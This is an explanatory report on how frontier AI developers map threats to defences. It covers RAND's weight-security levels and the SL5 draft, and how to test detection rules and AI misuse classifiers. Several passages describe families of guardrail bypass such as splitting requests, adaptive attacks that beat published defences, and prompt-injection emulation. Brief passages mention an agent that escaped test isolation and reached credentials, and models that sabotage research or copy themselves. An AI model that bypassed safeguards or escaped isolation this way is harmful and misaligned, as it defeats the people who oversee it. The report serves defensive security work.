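The largest mapping described here links ATT&CK to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of about 1,000 security and privacy controls. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre that works with industry, has published more than 6,300 links between ATT&CK techniques and these controls. A control can address many techniques, and several controls can address the same technique. For example, 18 access controls in its data have 1,328 links, an average of about 74 each. An analyst can look up a technique to find possible defences, or look up a control to see what protection the company would lose by dropping it.

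The mapping covers much less than the full catalogue. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope*, it includes technical and operational controls but not management controls, such as policies and procedures. It also omits physical measures, such as locked rooms, and techniques that attackers use only before they enter a network. These omissions are serious for a frontier developer because thieves might reach model weights by entering a data centre, and criminals who use AI to write malware often do so before they touch the victim's network.

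The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes a shorter set of recommended safeguards, which suits a company that would struggle with SP 800-53. The mapping that CIS (2024) published in May 2024 used version 8.2 of ATT&CK. Version 8 had come out in October 2020, so the mapping lacked any technique that MITRE had added since then. In 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense published a new mapping of the CIS safeguards, which companies can use to find gaps in their coverage.

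Analysts make these links by judgement. For a mapping of cloud security controls with more than 900 links, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) chose which security capabilities to include, compared the controls with ATT&CK's mitigations and techniques, and recorded which techniques each control could help mitigate. A link therefore means that a control could help, not that a particular company has set it up well. The Center has also found in its own case studies that defences can have gaps even when their documented coverage is good.

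MITRE's D3FEND catalogue links attacks and defences through the "digital artifacts" they both act on, such as files, logins and network connections. For example, a password file links an attack that reads it to a defence that encrypts it. These links help analysts find defences they might not have considered, but they don't show how well any of them would work.

D3FEND also describes what defences do in more detail than "prevents, detects or limits". According to Vectra AI's *MITRE D3FEND Explained*, it sorts more than 245 defensive techniques into seven categories: model (making an inventory of one's own systems), harden, detect, isolate, deceive, evict and restore. The extra categories can help a company find gaps in its defences, such as having several ways to detect an intruder but none to evict one.

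MITRE's *Mappings* page lists official links from D3FEND to ATT&CK's mitigations and to SP 800-53, so a company that already uses either one can find the matching D3FEND techniques. Users can now search ATLAS techniques in D3FEND too, according to MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log*. The method should work well for weight theft, because the weights are files in a storage system. It is probably harder to apply to misuse, where the attacker and the defence both act on a conversation.

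### Mappings for AI systems

The mitigations in ATLAS come closest to defences at the model. They include guardrails, safety training, query limits and protections for an agent's memory, and MITRE links each one to the techniques it addresses. A developer could use them to fill much of the row on training an imitation. They are less useful for the row on malicious code, where the victim is a hospital.

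SAFE-AI, also from MITRE, is guidance on securing systems that contain AI. US federal agencies generally choose their security controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue for information systems in general. SAFE-AI helps them choose controls for AI systems by combining that catalogue with ATT&CK, ATLAS and NIST's risk management frameworks. According to Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS*, SAFE-AI sorts the threats in ATLAS by which of four system elements they affect. This makes it useful to an agency that wants to run a chatbot securely, but less useful to the company that trained the model.

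Security researchers have also built AIDEFEND, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as an AI counterpart to D3FEND. It collects defences such as filters, rate limits and agent monitoring.

None of these mappings appears to cover all the safeguards a frontier developer uses against misuse. A developer can look up how to protect a server, but not how much protection an identity check adds to a classifier against a criminal seeking help with malware. In 2023, Ee and colleagues found no equivalent of SP 800-53 for AI and recommended that NIST or an industry body write one for frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum now suggests that companies link their own threat models to specific safeguards, such as refusing certain questions about software flaws or watching more closely for certain outputs. Each company could fill the gap for itself this way, but without a shared list, outsiders would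 find it hard to compare the results.

### RAND's security levels

RAND has worked through the whole process for weight theft, from the choice of adversary to the defences. Its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, draws on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report sorts adversaries into five classes of operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5, and gives each class a matching security level (SL). Later work still builds on the report, including SaferAI's risk models, which use its OC scale.

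| Adversary | Resources for one operation | Level | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Encrypted weights, access logs, a second factor at login |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying difficult, two-person approval |
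| OC4: standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output, protection of the weights during computation |
| OC5: top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5 | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

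OC3 covers both crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. An employee has far less money and skill than a syndicate but starts with access to the company's systems. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, and SL3 includes the measures needed for both.

#### How a level follows from an adversary

RAND lists 38 ways to steal or copy weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories:

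- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- AI-specific attacks, such as training an imitation
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

RAND usually included an attack vector only if there was evidence that someone had used it in the real world. It made exceptions when most of the experts who commented thought a new method was likely to work, or when several reported cases that were not public.

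The experts then helped RAND score each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each class of adversary. A score estimates the chance that a single operation could use the vector successfully against an average technology company with basic security. RAND's rule is to place a defence in the lowest level whose adversary scores above 1 on the vector the defence addresses.

If a vector scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, the defence against it belongs in SL4. If the experts had also given it a 2 for OC3, the defence would belong in SL3, and many more companies would need it. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered these eight.

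The rule is suitably cautious, because a thief needs only one route that works. But a score of 2 counts the same as a 5, so a company can't use the rule to decide what to fix first. RAND adjusted the levels after further discussions with experts, partly because the rule applies to one vector at a time and doesn't account for how defences work together.

A company that uses the scheme first chooses which adversary to defend against. The company makes this choice itself, but RAND's definitions help. Each of the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer can therefore ask whether its model is valuable enough to be among a state's few top priorities, and if it is not, SL4 may be enough.

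The levels are cumulative, and RAND generally advises companies to finish one before they spend heavily on the next. A company that needs to move up several levels within a few years should start early on whatever takes longest, such as new buildings. RAND also warns that strength against one category doesn't make up for weakness against another. For example, armed guards at the data centre won't help if someone has left a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

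#### The dispute over output limits

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every adversary, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. One of the most heated arguments was about limits on the data that can leave a system with access to the weights.

For SL4, RAND suggests that hardware limit a protected site's total output to a fraction of the size of the weights, such as 5% a year. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need 20 years to copy them all. But a thief might settle for a less precise copy or only part of the model. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to two years or less. An OC5 operation can last that long, so the limit can't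 be the only defence.

The limit also has to apply to everyone's combined output. At SL3, RAND suggests limiting total output through one type of research interface to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 10 gigabytes in this example. It also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each of perhaps 50 researcher accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the total limit. An attacker who controlled the account system could use all the quotas at once.

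Critics said that output limits would severely harm legitimate use, and the numbers support this objection for a public chatbot. A site that sent ten million 300-word answers a day would reach its 50-gigabyte limit in about three days. The developer could split the work among many sites, each with its own limit, but the total an attacker could take would grow with the number of sites. The limits are much more practical for a research system with a few hundred users.

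### Changes since 2024

RAND's original scheme covers only the theft or copying of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. These are valuable because, with better algorithms, the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

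Such knowledge is harder to protect than weights, since an employee can give away an important idea in a conversation, which a cap on outgoing data does little to prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, including six new ones, such as getting information out of people in conversation and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. The experts they consulted were most concerned about human intelligence gathering, and rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, mostly because of defenders' mistakes.

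Their main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people or computers hold all of it. This would slow research, because researchers would find it harder to learn from one another. It also affects the company's AI tools, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might reveal a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a separate set of five levels for insights, so a company could choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

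#### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the task force's standard in March 2026. It adds to and changes SP 800-53, and concentrates on work that a company has to begin years in advance, such as constructing buildings and getting security features into future chips.

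The standard isolates the whole research network from the internet. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which contain the systems that need direct access to the weights. Only tested and digitally signed code can run there, and each enclave must fit within one facility. A physical limit on bandwidth is meant to keep the weights from leaving even if the other defences fail. Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several distant sites.

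These restrictions would make a public chatbot impractical, but the standard is mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get a growing share of its value from using its models internally. Internal use avoids much of the dispute over output limits, because a research system doesn't have to answer millions of customers.

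The standard also covers sabotage and disruption, which RAND's 2024 levels did not address. It requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until automated checks and human reviewers have looked for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. A company that lists these checks as its defence against hidden attacks should therefore still treat the threat as unresolved.

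Version 0.1 has no measures specifically for misaligned models, although its threat model includes models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such models, and they will probably address the problem more directly in later versions. The defences do overlap for self-copying, because a bandwidth limit works whether a state or a model is trying to move the weights. They overlap less for sabotage, because a model doing research inside the network already has the access a foreign spy would have to gain.

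#### Whether companies can reach SL5 alone

The Task Force is now building prototypes of SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, an AI safety research programme. Others want governments to do more. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further, arguing that only the government has the powers and capabilities SL5 requires, including counterintelligence support and isolated facilities at secure locations. It also argues that companies have too little reason to pay for SL5, because each extra layer of security costs much more than the last while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society.

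The argument about money is convincing. A company's customers can't tell whether it has four independent layers or eight, and most of the damage from a stolen model could fall on other people. The argument about capability is only partly right. Thiergart and colleagues expect private companies to build isolated facilities, but they leave open whether private background checks can be good enough. A company can interview an applicant's references but can't search an intelligence service's files for signs that the applicant works for another state.

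## Testing whether matched defences work

A filled cell in a table of threats and defences does not prove that the defence works, but readers can easily mistake it for proof. Security teams often make this mistake with detection rules, which search a company's logs and raise an alert when something matches. Rule writers usually label each rule with the ATT&CK technique it is meant to detect, and software can then colour every labelled technique green on a chart called a heatmap.

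### The coverage fallacy

A product with "90% coverage" has at least one rule for 90% of ATT&CK's techniques, as Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) explain in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* The figure doesn't measure how many ways of performing each technique the rules would catch. But a firm that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often took 90% coverage to mean 90% secure, and chose products on that basis.

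In the 2020 survey in which 81% of enterprises said they used ATT&CK, 57% said they used it to find gaps in their security tools. The security company McAfee ran the survey with UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. 43% found it difficult to match events to tactics and techniques, and only 49% were highly confident that their tools would detect the cloud techniques in the catalogue. The survey collected opinions and did not test the tools. But if analysts struggle to tell which technique an event belongs to, their list of gaps is probably unreliable.

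Some labelled rules can't detect anything. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* describes a 2025 study of SIEMs, the systems that gather and search logs from across a company. On average, 13% of the rules could never raise an alert because of faults such as a missing log field, but a heatmap would still count them. Markovic's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) describes a later study of 14,652 detections, which found that 47% needed fixing.

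### Whether products agree on coverage

Virkud and colleagues compared the labels on the October 2022 rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK.

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| After removing rules below high risk | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |
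| After removing rules below high severity | 46% | No severity scores | 26% |

Vendors score their rules to indicate which alerts an analyst should look at first. About half of the coverage claimed by Splunk and Elastic came only from rules with scores so low that a busy analyst might never get to their alerts. The number of rules for each technique counted as covered also varied widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, but each product had just one rule for 10% to 13% of all ATT&CK techniques.

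None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and found a likely reason for all but two. The most common reason was that the suggested detection method didn't work well, often because it would produce too many false alarms. Other techniques can't be detected by software on a company's computers, such as an attacker reading the company's social media. Full coverage is therefore a poor goal, since a vendor could reach it only by adding bad rules. For the same reason, the 2025 finding that companies miss 79% of techniques is less bad than it sounds. It's more worrying that they covered only four of the ten techniques that attackers used most.

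Virkud and colleagues also checked whether the products gave the same threat the same labels. They found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware or a criminal group, that the rules of at least two products mentioned by name. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared any technique label. The labels matched completely for only one threat. Nine threats appeared in all three products, and four of the 141 labels for those threats were the same in all three.

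Some of this disagreement is harmless. A criminal group does many things, and each vendor may have written rules for different ones. But the products also disagreed about the same behaviour. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a tool that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic labelled it as command and control and Splunk labelled it as data theft. An analyst could reach different conclusions about what an intruder wanted, depending on which product the company had bought.

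MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that varied labels might be a good thing. That's reasonable if an analyst uses the label to understand an alert, but it doesn't help a buyer compare two coverage figures, because the products may be counting different things. The rules are now four years old and the percentages will have changed, but vendors still have to choose between overlapping techniques.

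### Implementation coverage

Attackers can usually perform a technique in several ways. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) illustrates this with five tools that find out which users are logged in to which machines. The tools can use different operating system functions, so a rule that catches one may miss another. Testing a rule against one tool therefore gives little evidence of whether it would catch the others.

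MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has developed a way to measure this. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) calls each distinct way of performing a technique an "implementation". For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows by typing a command, running a script or changing the system's settings directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company's implementation coverage for that technique is 2/8.

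Feffer adds two measures of each detection's quality. Robustness is how hard the rule would be for an attacker to avoid, and precision is how well it separates attacks from harmless activity. Version 2 of the method, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting The Pyramid v2.0.0*, grades robustness in five levels, which the table applies to the scheduled task.

| Level | What the rule relies on | Example |
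|---|---|---|
| 1 | Details that change easily | The name of the attacker's file |
| 2 | A tool the attacker brings | A feature of the attacker's own program |
| 3 | A tool already on the machine | Use of the built-in scheduling program |
| 4 | Something common to several implementations | A system change that most methods cause |
| 5 | Something common to every implementation | A system change that no method can avoid |

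Robust rules are often less precise. A level 3 rule that detects use of the built-in scheduling program will also flag ordinary administrators who use it. A level 1 rule may raise almost no false alarms, but an attacker can defeat it by renaming a file.

#### Two companies with the same green square

Suppose two companies both show scheduled tasks as green. The technique has eight implementations, and attackers use each equally often.

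| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation coverage | 2/8 | 6/8 |
| Robustness | Relies on a file name that half of attackers change | Relies on a system change they can't avoid |
| False alarms per day | 1 | 40 |
| Attacks that raise an alert | 2/8 × 1/2 = 12.5% | 6/8 = 75% |

Company B detects six times as many attacks as Company A. But if its analysts have time to read only one alert in five, they will see 15% of the attacks (0.75 × 0.2), barely more than Company A's 12.5%. Company B would gain more from making its rules more precise than from covering the last two implementations. For instance, it could ignore tasks that its own update system creates.

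How much protection these fractions represent also depends on which implementations attackers use. If nearly all attackers used the two that Company A covers, 2/8 would greatly understate its protection. If an attacker knew Company B's rules, they could use one of the two implementations the rules miss, and 6/8 coverage would offer no protection.

#### MITRE's case studies

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense tried these measures in two case studies in autumn 2026. One examined 144 rules that search Windows security logs, all written in Sigma, an open format for sharing detection rules. The Center concluded that the rules' ATT&CK labels did not show how deep or how good the detection was. The other case study examined the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage, robustness and precision.

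Volt Typhoon is a hard case because it avoids custom tools and uses what is already on the network. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading* summary, the group spent more than 300 days undetected inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Searching for known malware doesn't catch such a group, and a rule that flags administrators' tools will also flag legitimate use of them. A barrier between the utility's office network and its control systems protected its industrial equipment. The barrier worked without anyone having to recognise the intruder, so a company that can't detect such intruders precisely may do better to spend its money on prevention.

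MITRE has automated the measurements in a Detection Coverage Calculator, which reads Sigma rules and scores them. It draws on a catalogue of implementations that the Center built from ATT&CK and from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests, with a language model doing much of the sorting. This makes it practical to score hundreds of rules, but there are three things it can't do:

- It can't count implementations that nobody has recorded.
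- It uses standard precision scores, which may not suit a company with unusual habits. A software firm whose engineers create scheduled tasks all day will get more false alarms than a law firm with the same rule.
- It reads the rules without running them, so a rule that never fires because a log is missing could still get a good score.

A company therefore still has to carry out the technique on a test machine and see whether an alert arrives.

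### Safeguards on AI models

The same fallacy applies to AI model safeguards. A developer may write "detects" next to its misuse classifier after testing it on a large set of attempts to bypass the model's guardrails. But these attempts fall into families, such as rewording a request, inventing a harmless reason for it, or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. If the test set contains only one family, the results show only that the classifier covers that family.

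A high overall score on a large test set can hide a weakness against one family of attacks. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 900 reworded requests and 100 split ones. It stops 99% of the reworded requests (891) and 20% of the split ones (20), for a total of 911 out of 1,000. The developer could truthfully report that the classifier stops 91% of attempts, but an attacker who splits requests, as the espionage group GTG-1002 did, would get through 80% of the time. The developer should report results for each family separately, as Feffer does for implementations.

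Robustness and precision also apply to AI classifiers. A classifier that flags suspicious wording in requests is easy to evade, like a rule that matches a file name, because attackers can easily change the wording. A classifier that checks the model's answers is harder to evade, since a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information in some form, although attackers can ask the model to disguise it. Precision here means not blocking harmless requests. A biology student who keeps getting refusals will probably switch to another company's model.

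ATLAS has few entries on guardrail bypass, so developers have no public catalogue of bypass families comparable to MITRE's list of implementations. They have to write their own and may miss some families.

#### Attackers who adapt

Even a complete list of families would go out of date, because attackers learn from each refusal. An adaptive test lets the attacker see how the defence responds and change the next attempt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on 12 published defences against guardrail bypass and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Automated search methods that improved each attempt based on the last got past most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people, who together defeated every defence they faced.

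This is strong evidence that low success rates on a fixed set of attacks don't show that a defence works. It is weaker evidence about commercial services, where an attacker who makes thousands of attempts risks losing the account. The 12 defences used methods such as special prompts, extra training and filters, so the study doesn't measure how much protection account bans would add.

Anthropic has tested one of its own safeguards against both fixed and adaptive attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated test in which 86% of 10,000 bypass attempts succeeded against the unprotected model, compared with 4.4% against a model with classifiers on both requests and answers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

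In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of this system by trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got answers to all eight questions within about a week, one using a single method that worked on every question.

The automated test's 4.4% figure describes prepared prompts that can't react to a refusal, and nobody could have predicted from it whether a complete bypass existed. The contest showed that one did, but also that finding it took a lot of work. The figure of 3,700 hours is encouraging for a developer worried about a lone amateur, but less so for one worried about a well-funded group, or about attackers who use AI to do the searching, as Nasr and colleagues partly did. Hours of effort are probably a more useful result than a percentage, as long as the developer also reports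 the testers' skill and what help they had.

### Adversary emulation and red teaming

In adversary emulation, testers reproduce the known behaviour of a particular threat actor. In open-ended red teaming, they get a goal, such as copying a file or obtaining a forbidden answer, and may try anything the rules allow. Some companies also use "red teaming" to mean running a fixed list of prompts through a model, but that is closer to emulation and often doesn't correspond to any real attacker.

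Emulation tests only whether the defences would notice a particular group if it repeated what it did last time. Because the steps are written down, testers can repeat them after every change to the defences and compare the results. MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, for example, run a known attacker's behaviour against commercial products and record how that behaviour appears to a defender. A buyer can learn little from a good result about how a product would handle a different attacker, or the same one using new methods.

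The useful detail in these evaluations is which steps a product detected and what a defender would have seen on screen. MITRE declares no winners and advises buyers to study that detail. But Virkud and colleagues found 12 vendors advertising their performance, and the advertisements they examined reported headline figures such as coverage.

Red teaming is better for finding weaknesses nobody has listed. A tester who is free to choose might ignore the classifier and discover that an old version of the service runs without it. But the result depends heavily on the testers. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but when a team finds nothing in two weeks, the defences may be strong, or the team may have been unskilled or short of time. Red-team exercises are also hard to compare because each team tries different things.

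A developer can use both emulation and red teaming on the same threat. Emulation tests whether the developer has learned from a past attack. To emulate GTG-1002, testers would pose as someone else, split the work into small tasks, and have an agent attack 30 imitation companies on a practice network. They would count how many targets the agent reached before the developer's monitoring flagged the account. A red team would have the same goal but choose its own methods, to test whether the developer's defences work only against the methods used in the past attack. It might divide the work between two AI companies' models, as the attacker in the Mexican breach did.

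### Emulating attacks on AI systems

MITRE has begun building emulation tools for AI systems as part of its work on ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and a standard structure for playbooks, the scripts that set up and run a test. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Users can choose which model the chatbot runs on, so they can repeat the same attack on different models. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to release the code publicly and to add plugins for Caldera, its platform for automating emulation.

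The early scenarios appear to emulate a technique more than a particular adversary. This is understandable because most of the recent case studies in ATLAS come from researchers, and there are few real attackers whose habits MITRE could copy. A company chatbot is also a sensible starting point for the banks and other businesses that support the project. A frontier developer would need different playbooks, for example on weight theft or long misuse campaigns by paying customers.

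Unlike most ordinary software, language models generate text partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next. If an injection works 2% of the time, the chance that it fails on all of 50 runs is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. With 150 runs, that chance falls to about 5%. A playbook for an AI system should therefore call for running each attack many times and reporting the success rate, because a single pass or fail means very little.

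### Signs of a poor test

The easiest fault to spot in a test of a defence is a fixed set of attacks. Once developers know the set, they can tune the defence to it, deliberately or not, which raises the score without stopping any more real attackers. A test is more convincing if the testers kept some families of attack secret until the defence was finished, and if they knew how the defence worked when they designed their own attacks.

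Another bad sign is a test that includes no ordinary, harmless traffic. A filter that blocks everything stops every attack, so a detection rate is meaningless without a false alarm rate. The proportion of malicious requests also matters, because it affects how many alerts are correct. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In a test with 100 of each, more than 99% of its alerts are correct. On a service with a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, it catches 95 and wrongly flags about 5,000, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are correct. The developer would need a second check on those alerts before banning anyone.

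A report should also state how many attacks got through, which families they belonged to and how many attempts each one took. Developers have good reason to withhold the exact prompts, but they can publish the counts without helping an attacker. If a report lists no successful attacks, a reader should ask how long the testers tried and whether they were allowed to change their approach after a refusal.

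## Keeping threat models current and completing them

A threat model can go out of date without anyone noticing, because the document still looks complete. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations plan regular reviews. This is a sensible minimum, but a yearly review is too slow when developers release new models every few months. A company should also agree in advance which events will trigger an immediate review.

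### What should trigger a revision

| Event | Example | What to redo | Who usually hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model | It completes whole practice attacks that the last model failed | The probability of each step, and the ranking of threats | The evaluation team |
| A new tool or access route | An agent gains a connection to the internet | The steps an attacker could take, and the defences that still apply | The product or infrastructure team |
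| An incident, at the company or elsewhere | An agent breaks out of a test environment | The assumptions behind the scenarios | The incident response team |
| A changed catalogue | MITRE adds a technique or splits a tactic | The rows of the defence table, and the labels on old results | The threat intelligence team |

Developers should also update their threat models after incidents at other companies, because they build similar systems. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July got past a test's isolation controls and reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and service credentials, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Another developer could ask whether its own tests rely on the same kind of isolation, which credentials an escaped agent could find, and whether any of its threat scenarios start inside a test environment.

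A different team learns of each event first, so one named person should own the threat model, and the other teams should be required to report events to that person. The owner also needs the authority to delay a release until the revision is finished, and should probably work outside the product team, which has the most to lose from a delay.

Few events justify rebuilding a threat model from scratch. In the earlier example of stolen customer records, the company's priorities changed once AI raised one step's probability above 0.36. The owner can record that threshold beside the estimate and reopen the ranking only if tests of a new AI model suggest the probability has passed it.

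### When a catalogue changes

A new version of a catalogue can make results based on the old one out of date. Anthropic's study of banned accounts found that the most common tactic was "defense evasion", but version 19 of ATT&CK had already split that tactic into stealth and defence impairment when the study came out.

Guru and colleagues found defence evasion, the old tactic, in 84.4% of accounts. Judging by the names, disguising files (64.7%) now belongs under stealth and disabling security tools (54.9%) under defence impairment. Since both behaviours counted as defence evasion, at least 35.2% of accounts must have done both (64.7 + 54.9 − 84.4). Each new tactic also includes other techniques, so its full share of accounts could be higher. Only Anthropic, which has the records for each account, can work out the full shares.

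Remapping can also reveal a gap. Suppose a company has detection rules for 30 of the 40 techniques (75%) under the old tactic. After the split, it finds that its rules cover 28 of 30 stealth techniques but only two of ten defence impairment techniques. An intruder who switches off the security software would probably go unnoticed, which the combined figure did not show.

A company can keep the work manageable in four steps:

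1. Store the catalogue's version number with every label, and label techniques as well as tactics.
2. Let software handle simple replacements. MITRE publishes a machine-readable list of changes with each release. In version 19, for example, nine techniques for industrial systems became sub-techniques, and "default credentials" moved under "insecure credentials".
3. Give the splits to an analyst, who goes back to the original evidence.
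4. Relabel at least one earlier period. Otherwise, a chart of trends will show defence evasion falling to zero in April 2026.

MITRE issues a main release of ATT&CK about twice a year, with smaller ones in between, and updates ATLAS monthly. A small security team could relabel its results once a year and still read each set of release notes for new techniques.

### How companies share threat information

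The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of findings. Reporting means formally notifying an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Response means containing the damage. If a developer discovers a new way around its guardrails, it might share the method with competitors even though nobody has used it. If someone uses the method to cause serious harm, the developer may also have to report the incident.

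The Forum's six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as ways to bypass safeguards
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons

In its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum says its members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of guardrail bypasses. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving a classifier or designing a test. The Forum reports that the exchanges led to concrete improvements in security but gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvements were.

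On 6 April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

Companies also publish some of what they find. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists a series of OpenAI reports on malicious use, starting in February 2024. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of its data on attackers for Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. It also passes technical clues and findings to partners in government and industry. These reports are useful, but each company chooses its own cases and categories, so readers can't combine them into a single count.

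### Government channels in the United States

The newest government channel deals mainly with software flaws. The White House's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and distribute patches. In July, the administration launched a coordination group that includes developers of open-source models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

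The order also provides for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials may therefore learn what a new model can do before most defenders do, but testing it won't reveal how criminals use the models already on sale.

The White House's AI task force has begun to discuss that second problem. On 12 November, it considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed standards for developers to report safety incidents, but announced no rule on either.

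The existing legal protection is unstable. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and for three days early this year. It will expire again on 11 December unless Congress renews it. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035.

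It isn't clear how much the lapses have hurt. Michael Daniel, who leads an industry sharing group called the Cyber Threat Alliance, has seen little change. But experts told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. Both could be right, because companies that have shared malicious network addresses for years have habits and contracts to rely on, while a company with an unfamiliar AI incident has to ask its lawyers. The 2015 law doesn't specifically address AI, so the lawyers may well advise against sharing.

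The federal rule that would require critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents is also late. It missed its legal deadline in October 2025, and the White House has been reviewing it since 1 October this year. The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report. The warning is reasonable, though the Forum's members have an obvious interest in narrow reporting rules. A rule could address the problem by basing the duty on the incident itself.

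### What companies and governments don't share

The Forum's agreement doesn't clearly cover every part of an attack that uses a model. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to break into a hospital. The first category covers how the gang bypassed the chatbot's guardrails. But the threats category covers attacks on models, and the capabilities category covers what models can do, so neither clearly covers what the gang did to the hospital.

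Most defenders are also outside the Forum. In May, the Forum was still working to bring in other frontier developers and exploring how to share information with governments. Hospitals and water companies have to rely on what its members publish.

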